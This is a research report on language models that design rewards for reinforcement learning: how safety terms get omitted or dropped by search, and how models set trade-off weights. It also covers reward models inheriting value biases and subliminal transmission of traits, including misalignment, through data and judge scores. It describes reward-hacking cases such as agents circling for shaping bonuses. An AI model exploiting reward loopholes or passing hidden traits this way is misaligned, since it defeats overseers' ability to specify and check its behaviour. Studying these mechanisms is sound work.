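The short instruction specifies only that the robot should run forward at exactly 2 metres per second. The long one adds that the policy will run on a real robot and should be steady. It also requires the torso to stay level at a height of about 0.34, and the legs to move smoothly without reaching their joint limits.

GPT-4's final reward for the long instruction has five terms: speed, torso height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. The four safety terms all correspond to phrases in the instruction, and the code uses the instruction's number, 0.34. GPT-4 multiplied the terms together, so a robot that goes past a joint limit loses the whole reward for that step. The reward is good evidence that GPT-4 could turn stated requirements into working code, but much weaker evidence that it would have thought of those requirements unprompted.

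There are signs that GPT-4 wouldn't have added safety terms without being told to. The human-written reward for the same robot also penalises collisions and high motor torque. The long instruction mentions neither, and GPT-4's final reward has no term for either, even though Ma and colleagues give a torque penalty as their example of a safety term.

Given the short instruction, GPT-4 wrote a reward with two penalties it wasn't asked for, one for abrupt changes in the robot's actions and another for rotation of the body. These are sensible precautions for almost any robot, but they don't stop one from dragging its hip. The model alone isn't to blame for this, because the instruction never mentioned a real robot, and a dragging hip does no damage in a simulator.

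 The omission belongs at least as much to the person who wrote the instruction.

An instruction that mentioned the real robot but listed no requirements would help separate the two causes. The closest case is another DrEureka task, in which the robot balances on a yoga ball. GPT-4 was told to put safety ahead of performance and to penalise "unsafe or infeasible" actions, which left it some freedom. But the instruction also listed jittery and fast actions that could burn out the motors, and the final reward's two safety terms penalise abrupt changes and large actions, so GPT-4 mostly followed its instructions here too.

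*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to contracts. Economists expect contracts to be incomplete because covering every contingency is impossible or too expensive, and because the parties may prefer to renegotiate once they know more. If rewards are similar, people may leave out safety constraints for good reasons, not just through carelessness. For example, few people would think to forbid a robot from running on its hip until they had seen one do it.

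### How a search can discard safety terms

Suppose GPT-4 writes two rewards for the running robot, and only one includes a safety penalty for motor strain. The agent trained with the penalty avoids straining its motors, so it runs slightly slower. The search scores only speed, so it discards the reward with the penalty and gives GPT-4 the other one as the starting point for the next batch.

Ma and colleagues say they changed Eureka because an agent in simulation can often score higher by over-exerting its motors or moving unnaturally, which pushes the search towards rewards without safety terms.

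Their own numbers show how this could happen. At each step, the fitness score for running is

exp(−(v − 2)² / 0.25),

where v is the forward speed. A robot moving steadily at 1.83 metres per second would score 0.89 per step, and one moving at 1.70 would score 0.70. If the two rewards in the table above had competed in the same search, the one whose robot fell over in reality would have won by more than a quarter.

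However, the team didn't measure how often this happens, which would require counting the safety terms in all the candidates and checking whether the search discarded them more often than chance. Plain Eureka's winning reward still contained two penalties, so the search had not removed every safety term.

The search can also keep a safety term, as it did in the yoga-ball task, where the score is the number of steps the robot stays on the ball. In a published example from the search, GPT-4 raised the weight on smooth movement from 0.1 to 0.5 after one round of feedback, and the final reward for the task used a weight of 1. A jerky robot presumably falls off sooner, so smooth movement helps the score. The selection effect should appear only where safety lowers the score that the search uses.

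#### Two robot-arm tasks

A student project from a Stanford reinforcement-learning course offers some further evidence. The students had GPT-4o write rewards for two simulated robot-arm tasks: picking up and placing an object, and sliding an object to a target. They compared one-shot rewards with rewards refined in a loop like Eureka's, and tried adding penalties for rough movement.

This is a course report, and the students used proxies for safety instead of measuring forces or collisions directly. An "action violation" is a command to the arm above a set size, and a "jerk violation" is too large a change between consecutive commands. In the table, "correlation" is between an attempt's total reward and its success, and the other figures are percentages.

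| Task and reward | Success | Correlation | Action violations | Jerk violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, one-shot | 37 | 0.88 | 34.1 | 31.8 |
| Pick and place, refined | 52 | 0.96 | 15.5 | 24.4 |
| Pick and place, added penalties | 3 | 0.99 | 59.2 | 0.1 |
| Slide, one-shot | 14 | 0.28 | 15.6 | 8.8 |
| Slide, refined | 64 | 0.87 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
| Slide, added penalties | 62 | 0.82 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

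Refinement favors better performance, so the selection effect should make movement rougher. That happened in only one of the four comparisons, where the violation rate for jerk rose in the sliding task. The other three violation rates fell.

Adding penalties sharply reduced violations in the sliding task and hardly changed success. In pick and place, success fell from 52% to 3%. Action violations also rose, even though the penalties covered large actions, possibly because an arm can push hard without any jerk if it pushes steadily. Pick-and-place success was 27% with a tenth of the penalty weight, and the sliding task failed every time with ten times the weight.

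Ma and colleagues describe this danger in adding safety terms afterwards. If a penalty is too large relative to the other terms, the agent becomes too cautious to do the task. They preferred to have GPT-4 balance all the terms while writing the reward. The correlation was 0.99 despite the collapse because the reward ranked the rare successes above the failures, but it didn't help the agent succeed more often.

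A different kind of penalty, for deviating from a policy trained only on success, had the opposite side effect. It raised pick-and-place success to 93% but more than doubled jerk violations, to 57.5%.

The students treated the object in the pick-and-place task as fragile, but GPT-4o's one-shot reward depended only on the object's distance from its goal. The students say they gave GPT-4o a description of the task and the available variables, and they don't report telling it that the object was fragile. If they didn't, the missing protection comes from a gap in the instructions. GPT-4o's reward for the sliding task did include a small penalty for large actions, a general precaution it left out of the pick-and-place reward.

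### What the simulator cannot measure

Reward code can use only the quantities that the simulator supplies. The simulator for the yoga-ball task treated the ball as a rigid solid, whereas the real one was hollow, bouncy and soft. No reward could have penalised the robot for pressing too deeply into the ball, because the simulated ball never changed shape. The team instead told GPT-4 about the difference when asking it to choose the randomization settings. The real robot stayed on the ball for about 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, so a policy can still work despite a known gap in the simulator.

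A simulator can also give wrong measurements. In a task where a robot hand rotates a cube, the simulator sometimes gave extreme readings for the cube's speed. The team therefore asked for a rotation speed of only about 0.25 radians per second and capped the fitness score at the same value. Someone had to know that the measurements were unreliable, because reading the reward code would not have revealed the problem.

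In other cases the simulator has the necessary data, but what the person wants is hard to express in code. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should trot but instead pulls itself along with its front legs while its hind legs drag. It moves forward and earns a high reward, but anyone watching could see the fault. The paper's system uses a video-language model, which takes video as input and produces text, to describe such faults so that the next reward can address them.

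The extra feedback made no difference to how well an ordinary trot matched the request, with agents from Eureka and ROOT both rated 4.67 out of 5. For a sideways crab-like crawl, Eureka's agent received 2.56 and ROOT's 4.44. A video-language model also gave these ratings, so ROOT's advantage may partly lie in what such models notice. People preferred ROOT's agents by a modest margin, in 51–63% of pairwise comparisons.

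### What an omission can cost

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves what happens when an agent fully optimises a reward that omits something a person values. In the paper's model, the world has several attributes, and the person always prefers more of each. A shared limit stops them from all rising indefinitely, and each has a lowest possible value. The reward increases with some attributes and ignores the others.

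Their first theorem is that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the reward omits is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward counts. This would increase the reward, so the optimisation could not have settled.

For example, suppose a robot can divide 10 units of effort between speed s and care c, and the person's satisfaction is √s + √c. An even split gives √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47. A robot rewarded only for speed ends with s = 10 and c = 0, which gives √10 + √0 ≈ 3.16.

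The loss may not show at first. If the robot starts with s = 1 and c = 9, satisfaction is 4. As the robot shifts effort into speed, satisfaction rises to 4.47 at the even split, falls back to 4 at s = 9 and ends at 3.16. Someone who checked only the first half of this shift would think the reward was working.

The theorem doesn't imply that the person always ends up worse off. If the robot started with 2 units of each and left the rest unused, satisfaction would be 2.83, so even the speed-only agent would improve on that.

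A second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can grow without limit. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad for the person. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The robot example doesn't meet the second condition, because care can't fall below zero. A robot that could destroy things worth far more than the time it saves would come closer to meeting it.

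Both results assume that the agent fully maximises the reward, though real training usually stops earlier. They also assume that the attributes compete for resources once the shared limit is reached. The running robot fits the second assumption fairly well, since it ran 0.13 metres per second faster in simulation, but with worse posture, when the reward left out safety requirements. The yoga-ball robot fits it less well, because smooth movement probably improved its score.

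The first theorem still applies if the reward lists more attributes but omits even one, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. First, the agent could leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain in reward is a real gain for the person. They acknowledge that this is difficult when the set of attributes is large and unknown. Second, the person could keep revising the reward, which works in their model if the agent doesn't waste resources and the world changes slowly enough for the person to react.

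### Stating the rules

If someone can state a constraint, they don't have to trade it off against the rest of the reward. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes translating a written rule, such as "Do not reveal private data", into a separate cost. The agent then maximises its reward while keeping the expected total cost below a fixed limit. In the example above, a rule requiring at least 4 units of care would make the speed-only agent choose s = 6 and c = 4. Satisfaction would be 4.45, almost the best possible, even though the rule only roughly guesses the right balance.

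A model can still make mistakes when it turns a stated rule into code. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, using agents that first choose a subtask, such as fetching an egg, and then the movements to carry it out. They gave GPT-4o the task, parts of the simulator's code and rules about how the agent should behave.

The researchers compared two kinds of reward. A *flat* reward depends only on the current state and movement. A *hierarchical* reward has two parts. One scores movements given the current subtask, and the other scores the choice of subtask given the previous one.

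The table shows the percentage of agents that achieved the best possible score on each rule. For the rewards that GPT-4o wrote, it includes only agents that completed the task.

| Rule | Task reward only | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid hazardous zones while carrying supplies | 0 | 62.5 | 76.9 |
| Avoid a stool on the way to pick up or drop an egg | 0 | 0 | 75.0 |
| Deliver all supplies of one type before switching | 20.0 | 12.5 | 76.9 |
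| Deliver a different type of food each time | 0 | 0 | 87.5 |
| Chop ingredients in a given order | 0 | 10.0 | 92.9 |

The first row shows that stating a safety rule can help even with a flat reward. The difference between 62.5% and 76.9% is small, especially since each percentage seems to come from only a few agents.

GPT-4o did write a penalty for being near the stool, but in the flat rewards it applied only when the agent picked up or put down an object, so the agent could pass close to the stool on the way without losing points. Agents trained on flat rewards averaged −35.2 on the stool rule, compared with −23.4 for agents whose reward ignored the rule, although the flat-reward results varied widely. A flat reward has no direct information about whether the agent is on its way to an egg, whereas the hierarchical reward receives the current subtask. Agents trained on the hierarchical reward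 averaged −3.8.

Missing information also explains some of the other failures. A flat reward has no information about which item the agent delivered last, so GPT-4o often invented a variable for it, and the code failed. By contrast, a flat reward could in principle express the chopping rule, but the code had to work out from coordinates which ingredient the agent was chopping, and only one flat reward did this correctly.

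Qian and colleagues also avoided a search that favours the fastest agent. They generated eight rewards at a time, removed those with invalid code and kept those whose agents performed the task above a set threshold. A reward with a safety term could therefore pass even if its agent was slightly slower. In the DrEureka comparison, a threshold of 1.5 metres per second in simulation would have kept both rewards, but someone would still have had to check which one was safe.

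Thirty people then rated videos of agents from two of the three simulated settings. For the chopping rule, the average rating out of 5 was 4.47 with hierarchical rewards and 1.70 with flat ones. Ratings for avoiding hazards were similar for both. The participants judged each agent against the written rules, so their ratings measure how well the rewards captured those rules, not whether GPT-4o would have protected anything the rules left out.

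## How the designer's values enter the reward

A reward can have a term for everything the person asked for and still reflect someone else's priorities, because each term needs a weight. Suppose a person tells a designer model that a delivery robot should "deliver quickly and safely", and the model writes a cost for the robot to minimise:

cost = minutes taken + c × near-misses

Here c is the number of extra minutes that count as much as one near-miss. Route A takes 10 minutes with 0.5 expected near-misses, and route B takes 15 minutes with 0.1. Their penalties are 10 + 0.5c and 15 + 0.1c, which are equal at c = 12.5. The robot takes the route with the lower penalty, which is A if the model writes c = 5 (12.5 against 15.5) and B if it writes c = 30 (18 against 25).

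Both rewards follow the instruction, which doesn't specify c. The model has to choose a value because the code needs a number, and leaving out the near-miss term is the same as setting c to zero. Using a fixed limit on expected near-misses also requires choosing a number. If the robot must take the fastest route within the limit, it takes B when the limit is 0.2 and A when the limit is 0.6.

The exact value of c doesn't always matter. If a person would choose c = 40 and a model writes c = 15, the two values imply different judgements of how bad a near-miss is, but both favour route B. The difference between 10 and 15 is much smaller, but it changes the route.

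A model's ratings of individual events may also conflict with its judgement of whole outcomes. In *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, the grid-world study mentioned earlier, GPT-3.5 rated events from −10 to 10, giving −10 to killing a person and −3 to breaking a vase. One grid had only two paths to the goal, one through a person and the other through ten vases. Breaking all ten vases added up to −30, so the path through the person earned the higher reward. When GPT-3.5 compared the two outcomes directly, it preferred the broken vases.

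The researcher had set the scale, and its lower limit meant that a death could count at most 3.3 times as much as a vase. Terrible trade-offs in a reward are therefore weak evidence that the designer model prefers those trade-offs.

### Who gets a phone call

The weights determine who receives help in a public-health programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit. ARMMAN sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers, and health workers phone some of them to keep them listening. There are far too few workers to phone everyone, so a planning program selects whom to call. Its usual reward gives one point for each woman who is listening. If the reward gives more points for some women than for others, those women get more of the calls.

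In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini Pro write such rewards for 16 requests. They ran the experiments in a simulation based on anonymised data from 7,668 mothers. For each request, they also wrote their own reward, which Gemini didn't see.

Two of their published examples show how much the exchange rates can differ. The table gives the value of a listening mother in the favoured group relative to one outside it, calculated from the published formulas.

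| Request | Researchers' reward | Gemini's first version | Gemini's revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the oldest mothers | 21 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Favour both ends of the age range | 21 for each end | 3.5 for older, 5.3 for younger | 101 for oldest, 141 for youngest |

In the first example, Gemini picked the right group but gave it a much lower weight than the researchers did, and the revision lowered that weight further. In the second, the revised weights were far higher than the researchers', and the youngest mothers counted 1.4 times as much as the oldest. The errors are in opposite directions, so they don't suggest a consistent preference about how strongly to favour a group. Behari and colleagues also noticed that Gemini often searched for weights in steps of a factor of ten, which looks more like a habit of using round numbers than a moral judgement.

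Unlike Eureka's search, this one had no fitness score. A program simulated the calls under each reward and reported how listening was spread across age, income and education groups. Gemini then chose the reward whose results best matched the request, so it also judged how much priority was enough.

Even so, the rewards worked fairly well by the researchers' measure, on which random calls score 0 and the researchers' own reward scores 1. The usual reward, which treats all mothers equally, averaged 0.57. Gemini's first versions averaged 0.87 and its revised versions 0.93. Quite different weights seem able to lead to similar calls, just as c = 15 and c = 40 lead to the same route. But the researchers' ratio of 21 to 1 is only one interpretation of the request. A health worker who wanted a mild preference for older mothers might have found Gemini's 1.7 closer to what they meant.

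Gemini did worst at finding the right group when the request was ambiguous. In a request about "technically challenged" mothers, the researchers meant women who relied on a husband's or family phone. Gemini's first version favoured women who were illiterate, used a husband's phone or took calls in the evening. Its revised version required a husband's phone and a link to certain health organisations. Misreading the request has the same kind of effect as changing the weights, because it moves calls from one group of women to another.

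#### Taking the choice away from the model

In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) studied requests that favour two groups at once, such as older women and women with low incomes. Their simulations used data from the same programme and included 2,100 women, with 210 calls available at each of 12 steps. Gemini Pro wrote 20 candidate rewards for each request.

When Gemini also chose among the candidates, its choices were hard to predict. Sometimes it clearly favoured one group over the other. In many cases it picked a reward when another candidate would have been better for both groups, and some of its picks harmed one of the groups it was supposed to help. A request to favour low-income women also had the unrequested effect of reducing listening among highly educated women.

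Verma and colleagues therefore moved the choice out of the model. Their system scores every candidate reward on each part of the request, and the user selects the rule for choosing among them. Suppose one reward raises listening by 20% in one group and 2% in the other, while another raises it by 9% in both. A rule that maximises the total gain selects the first reward (22 against 18), while a rule that maximises the smaller of the two groups' gains selects the second (9 against 2).

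They compared this system, using the rule that maximises the total, with letting Gemini choose. They also tested whether it helped to add a request to leave other groups unaffected. In the table, "unintended shift" measures how much the distribution of listening changed for characteristics that the original request didn't mention.

| Who chose the reward | Request to leave other groups unaffected | Combined gain for favoured groups (%) | Unintended shift |
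|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | No | 6.8 | 0.302 |
| Gemini | Yes | −0.3 | 0.276 |
| User's rule | No | 13.1 | 0.316 |
| User's rule | Yes | 15.4 | 0.099 |

When Gemini was choosing, stating the extra wish in words eliminated the gain and barely reduced the side effects. With the explicit rule, the side effects fell by about two thirds and the favoured groups still gained.

Some of this advantage probably comes from better information, since the rule used simulated scores for every candidate. Gemini also still interprets what favouring each group means, even though the user controls the trade-off between the groups. To score a candidate on "favour low-income women", the system uses another reward that Gemini wrote for that request alone.

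Both studies show that Gemini set trade-offs that the instruction left open. They can't show that those trade-offs reflect a lasting trait of Gemini, because neither set of results compares its rewards with those of another designer model.

### Rubrics and their weights

Rubrics also set trade-offs between the qualities of an answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. These labels determine how much each criterion counts. If an essential criterion were worth five points and an optional one were worth one, an answer could make up for missing one essential criterion by meeting five optional ones. The models also saw a reference answer for each question, which limited their freedom over what counts as correct, but they still decided how much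 each part matters.

*RubricRAG* (2026) makes the most direct comparison between model-written and human-written rubrics, using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and a set of research questions. Without examples to follow, the models' rubrics shared little wording with the human ones, though their criteria matched moderately in meaning, as judged by a language model. The paper concludes that models capture some of the general intent but miss the fine detail and the clinically grounded criteria. Adding a few examples to the prompt helped only modestly. Retrieving rubrics for similar questions brought the wording closest to the human versions, but did less well on meaning.

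Low overlap in wording is weak evidence of different values, because two doctors would also phrase their criteria differently. The moderate match in meaning is more informative, but interpreting it requires knowing how closely two human-written rubrics match each other. A missing clinical criterion could also reflect a lack of medical knowledge rather than different priorities.

Training results don't establish whether language models that write rewards pass on their own misconceptions and values. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports that three language models improved after training on model-written rubrics for 2,000 user queries. GPT-4.1 judged that improvement, so any preference it shared with the rubric writer would count as better quality. In *Autorubric* (2026), experts settled on about seven criteria per prompt, and a Gemini model only scored the answers. The average score on held-out prompts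 rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but those prompts were also used to choose the best version of the agent, which probably inflates the result. To isolate the effect of who writes the rubric, researchers would have to train matched agents on human-written and model-written rubrics for the same prompts, then have people who wrote neither set of rubrics judge the answers.

### What a reward model inherits

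Reward code passes on only what is written in it, but a reward model can pass on much more because developers usually build it from an existing language model. They start with that model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and train it further on people's choices between pairs of answers. Those choices serve as the instruction, but the reward model starts with everything the language model had already learned.

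Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much of this survives in ten leading reward models built from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every item in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The researchers then checked where words from two psychological dictionaries ranked.

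One dictionary covers *agency*, meaning individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and *communion*, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends"). The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as expected if it reflects a preference. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

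The other dictionary covers moral concerns. For questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. This evidence is less clear, because only the difference for care reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models ranked the words higher for both questions, which suggests that they may favour those words regardless of the question.

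#### Tracing the difference to its source

Christian and colleagues measured how likely each language model itself was to produce the words, and found the same split between agency and communion. The split appeared in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions trained only to predict text.

They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. In theory, training a model on a reward multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. So if an answer has probability p in one model and q in the other, the reward that would turn the first model into the second is log(q/p), up to a constant and a scale.

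The raw ratio gives too much importance to meaningless fragments that neither model would ever write, so the researchers used

½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.4 and Llama gives it 0.1, the score is about −0.35. A fragment with probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion has a larger log ratio, but its score is only about −0.000003. By this measure, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama scored "Freedom" above "Love" in all 21 model pairings tested, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

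#### How long it lasts

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves, using the same data and settings for a Llama model and a Gemma model so that only the starting model differed. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap between the two narrowed early but levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. On another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 preferences or more to largely remove the gap.

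Reward models built from Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, were an exception and still differed from both the Llama and Gemma versions after 100,000 preferences. An outside team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models also still differed greatly from each other after more than 630,000 preferences, though that team had used a training method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

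This is close to the same-instruction comparison described at the start of the report, and it is good evidence of inheritance. It doesn't show which starting model's values are closer to those of the people who supplied the preferences. The main tests also used one-word answers, although earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in longer answers.

#### Whose opinions score highly

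Reward models can share a bias as well as differ from one another. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven reward models to score the possible answers to 493 American opinion-survey questions, converted each model's scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

Overall agreement between reward models and people depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, agreement ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 is perfect. Part of that range may come from how the scores were converted, since widely spaced scores will look like stronger opinions than closely spaced ones, even when both rank the answers in the same order.

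The ranking of groups was more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models. The models best matched the views of people from the American South and people with less formal education. They agreed closely on which income groups they matched best (0.91) but hardly at all on citizenship groups (0.05). Elle also found stereotypes in the reward models, though these varied by model. Adding a description of a target group to the prompt didn't reliably move the scores towards that group's views.

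These results show whose opinions the reward models favour, but not why. The cause could be the starting language model, the people who supplied the preferences or the way the survey questions were turned into prompts.

#### A preference for familiar writing

Reward models may also favour the writing style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* tested this with five reward models and 4,800 answers. For each of ten language models, the researchers measured how likely it was to write each answer compared with the other nine. They then checked whether answers more typical of one model received higher or lower rewards.

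The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models, some positive and some negative. At that level, style would account for 4–16% of the variation in how the answers ranked. Some of this could reflect quality, since answers typical of a strong model may be better. The researchers reduced other biases, such as a preference for long or short answers, by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activity. They class the style bias as one that resists this correction.

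A model can also seem to favour its own work when that work is better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), most language models gave their own choices higher scores in a blind test, but the difference vanished after the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge. Many models did raise the score when told that a choice was their own and lower it when told that it came from another model, regardless of who had made it.

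### Traits that pass on without being written down

A model can sometimes pass on a preference through text unrelated to that preference. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those sequences also came to prefer owls. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports the same effect for broadly misaligned behaviour. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, the mechanism is still unclear, and many of the traits tested, such as favourite animals and trees, were simple.

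Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model passed hidden traits to a student only when both came from the same base model. If that condition holds generally, a designer model could pass hidden traits to models from the same base but not to a robot's control policy. Later papers disagree about when the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) links it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effect needs neither LoRA nor a shared starting point, size or architecture. Its experiments used models that had not yet been trained for chat, so the result may not hold for the chat models in the original study.

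Two studies have tested whether traits can also pass through rewards. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a biased model judged which of two answers was better. Neutral student models trained on these choices picked up the judge's trait, even though each choice carries only one bit.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to the set-up in this report. The student trained only on its own answers and one judge's scores, and the paper claims to be the first to show that a hidden trait can reach a student this way. The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely.

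Suppose three answers to a question about tax receive scores of 6, 7 and 8. Training makes the third answer more likely and the first less likely. If a stronger preference for owls would also make the student more likely to give the third answer, training slightly strengthens that preference. The effect of one answer is small, but the effects of many can add up if the judge's scores consistently favour such answers. The paper describes this as a covariance between the scores and how strongly each answer's probability depends on the student's preference. To a first approximation, a training step does not pass on a trait if that covariance is zero.

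An agent trained with reward code receives only the number the code produces and never learns to imitate the code's text. Any preference the code passes on must therefore be in its terms, weights and conditions, where someone could find it, like the extra weight on the youngest mothers in Gemini's reward. With a rubric, reading the criteria may not reveal every preference, because *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a judge's scores can carry something the criteria don't mention.

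### When the default is what the person wanted

The designer model can make a choice for the person without distorting what they want. The delivery robot needs a value of c, and the person didn't give one. If the model writes 30 and the person would prefer route B after seeing both routes, the model has chosen well. In the terms used earlier, the reading gap has made up for the instruction gap. The person can check this without knowing their own value of c, by deciding whether avoiding 0.4 expected near-misses is worth five extra minutes.

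*Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* offers some early evidence that models' defaults can match what people want. In a simple grid with a vase on the shortest path, an ordinary agent broke the vase in 215 of 300 test runs after training. An agent that also received GPT-3.5's ratings as rewards never broke it.

The researcher also asked 15 people to rate the five events in the experiments. GPT-3.5's ratings matched the human average or fell within the range of human answers for every event except eating in public. That phrase was ambiguous, since GPT-3.5 treated it as eating in a restaurant while some raters thought of eating on public transport.

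This is a small test, and most people would agree about events such as killing someone or showering in public. Even when a model's ratings of separate events match human ones, that does little to guarantee that people would accept the trade-offs those ratings imply. GPT-3.5's ratings for the person and the vase were in line with the human ones, but adding them up made one death better than ten broken vases. Human ratings on the same scale could have led to the same result. To find out whether people accept a trade-off, researchers have to ask about it directly.

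A default is also less likely to suit everyone where cultures differ. In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2026) gave 17 language models 2,182 everyday dilemmas about family, work and similar matters. Each dilemma came with ten pieces of advice, each based on the values of a different cultural region. All 17 models chose the Nordic advice most often, on average 20.2% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. They chose the Eastern European advice and the Middle Eastern and North African advice least often, each just under 6% of the time. OpenAI's o3 wrote the advice and, although human reviewers checked it, may have made some regions' advice more appealing than others'.

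The models in that study chose advice and did not write rewards, so the study shows only what values a designer model might bring to writing them. If one of those models wrote a rubric for advice on sharing family duties, it might give more credit to equality than to respect for elders. A Nordic user might never notice this preference in an agent trained with that rubric, but a user in Cairo could find that the agent's advice repeatedly overlooked what mattered to them.

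Reward models have trouble with cultural values too. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models could pick the answer that suited a given culture from four options. The best model averaged 76.5% accuracy across ten cultures, compared with 25% for guessing. Questions about values were the hardest, and most models relied more on surface features, such as an explicit mention of the culture, than on whether the content fitted that culture.

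## Which errors in a reward reach the trained agent

Two errors described earlier had very different effects. Eureka's reward for the robot hand contained a penalty that worked backwards, yet the hand's task score went up. One of Haiku's rewards for DoorKey gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles instead of solving the puzzle. An error matters if it changes which behaviour gets the highest total reward. It can also matter if it makes the best behaviour harder to find.

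### Errors that change nothing

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number does not change the ranking of policies. A robot that gets 10 points per metre instead of 1 still has the same best route. Adding a constant b to the reward at every step also leaves the ranking unchanged in a task that never ends, because it adds b/(1 − γ) to the total of every policy. But in DoorKey, reaching the goal ends the attempt, so a positive constant would reward the agent for delay and could cause reward flooding.

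The safe form of shaping bonus described at the start of the report, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), is built from a *potential* Φ. It is harmless for a less obvious reason, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved. Over three steps, from state s₀ to state s₃, the agent collects these discounted bonuses:

- step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

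The middle terms cancel, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). As the agent takes more steps, the first term shrinks towards zero if Φ is bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy because the agent doesn't choose where it starts.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides about the 1999 paper, gives the example of a bicycle that moves along a line of positions towards a goal worth 100 points. Each move costs 1 point. If each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, one move forward and one back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point. Without discounting, riding back and forth forever therefore earns more than reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 at each position towards the goal, moving back also loses 3 points. The two moves then earn 2 − 4 = −2, the same as with no bonus. The slides also cite a 1998 experiment in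 which a simulated bicycle earned rewards for driving towards a goal but lost nothing for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Potential-based shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. As Klassen points out, it lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best possible value with shaping also falls 0.1 short without it. This is useful because training seldom finds the best policy.

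Every state that ends an attempt must also have a potential of zero, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). Suppose an attempt can end at a goal worth 1 point or in a pit worth 0, and the pit has a potential of 5 because it lies next to the goal. An agent that falls into the pit receives nearly 5 points, and no later step cancels them.

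### A language model's guess as the potential

The theorem allows any potential within fixed limits, so a designer model could supply one without its mistakes changing the best policy. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose a system in which a language model splits a task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress on the current one from 0 to 1. The potential is this score times a constant. They argue that bad scores can slow learning but can't change which policies are best. They also tested four potentials on a puzzle with three states, and the best policy was the same each time, even with a potential 10 to 20 times as large as the puzzle's own rewards.

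However, their formula scores the start and end of each step against the same subgoal, so the terms don't cancel when the subgoal changes. Suppose the agent picks up a key, and the new state scores 1 for "get the key" but only 0.2 for the next subgoal, "open the door". If the constant is 1, the agent receives about 1 at the end of the first step and loses only 0.2 at the start of the second. It keeps about 0.8 as a bonus for finishing the subgoal, and the theorem doesn't cover such bonuses. Scoring the end of each step against the new subgoal would fix this. The three-state check couldn't reveal the problem, because each state had a single potential.

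The gap matters more when the subgoals are wrong. On 20 grid-world tasks, plans from the model Qwen-2.5 averaged eight subgoals, of which an average of 5.3 matched nothing in a hand-written plan. Subgoals were matched by shared words, so the comparison may have missed some that were phrased differently.

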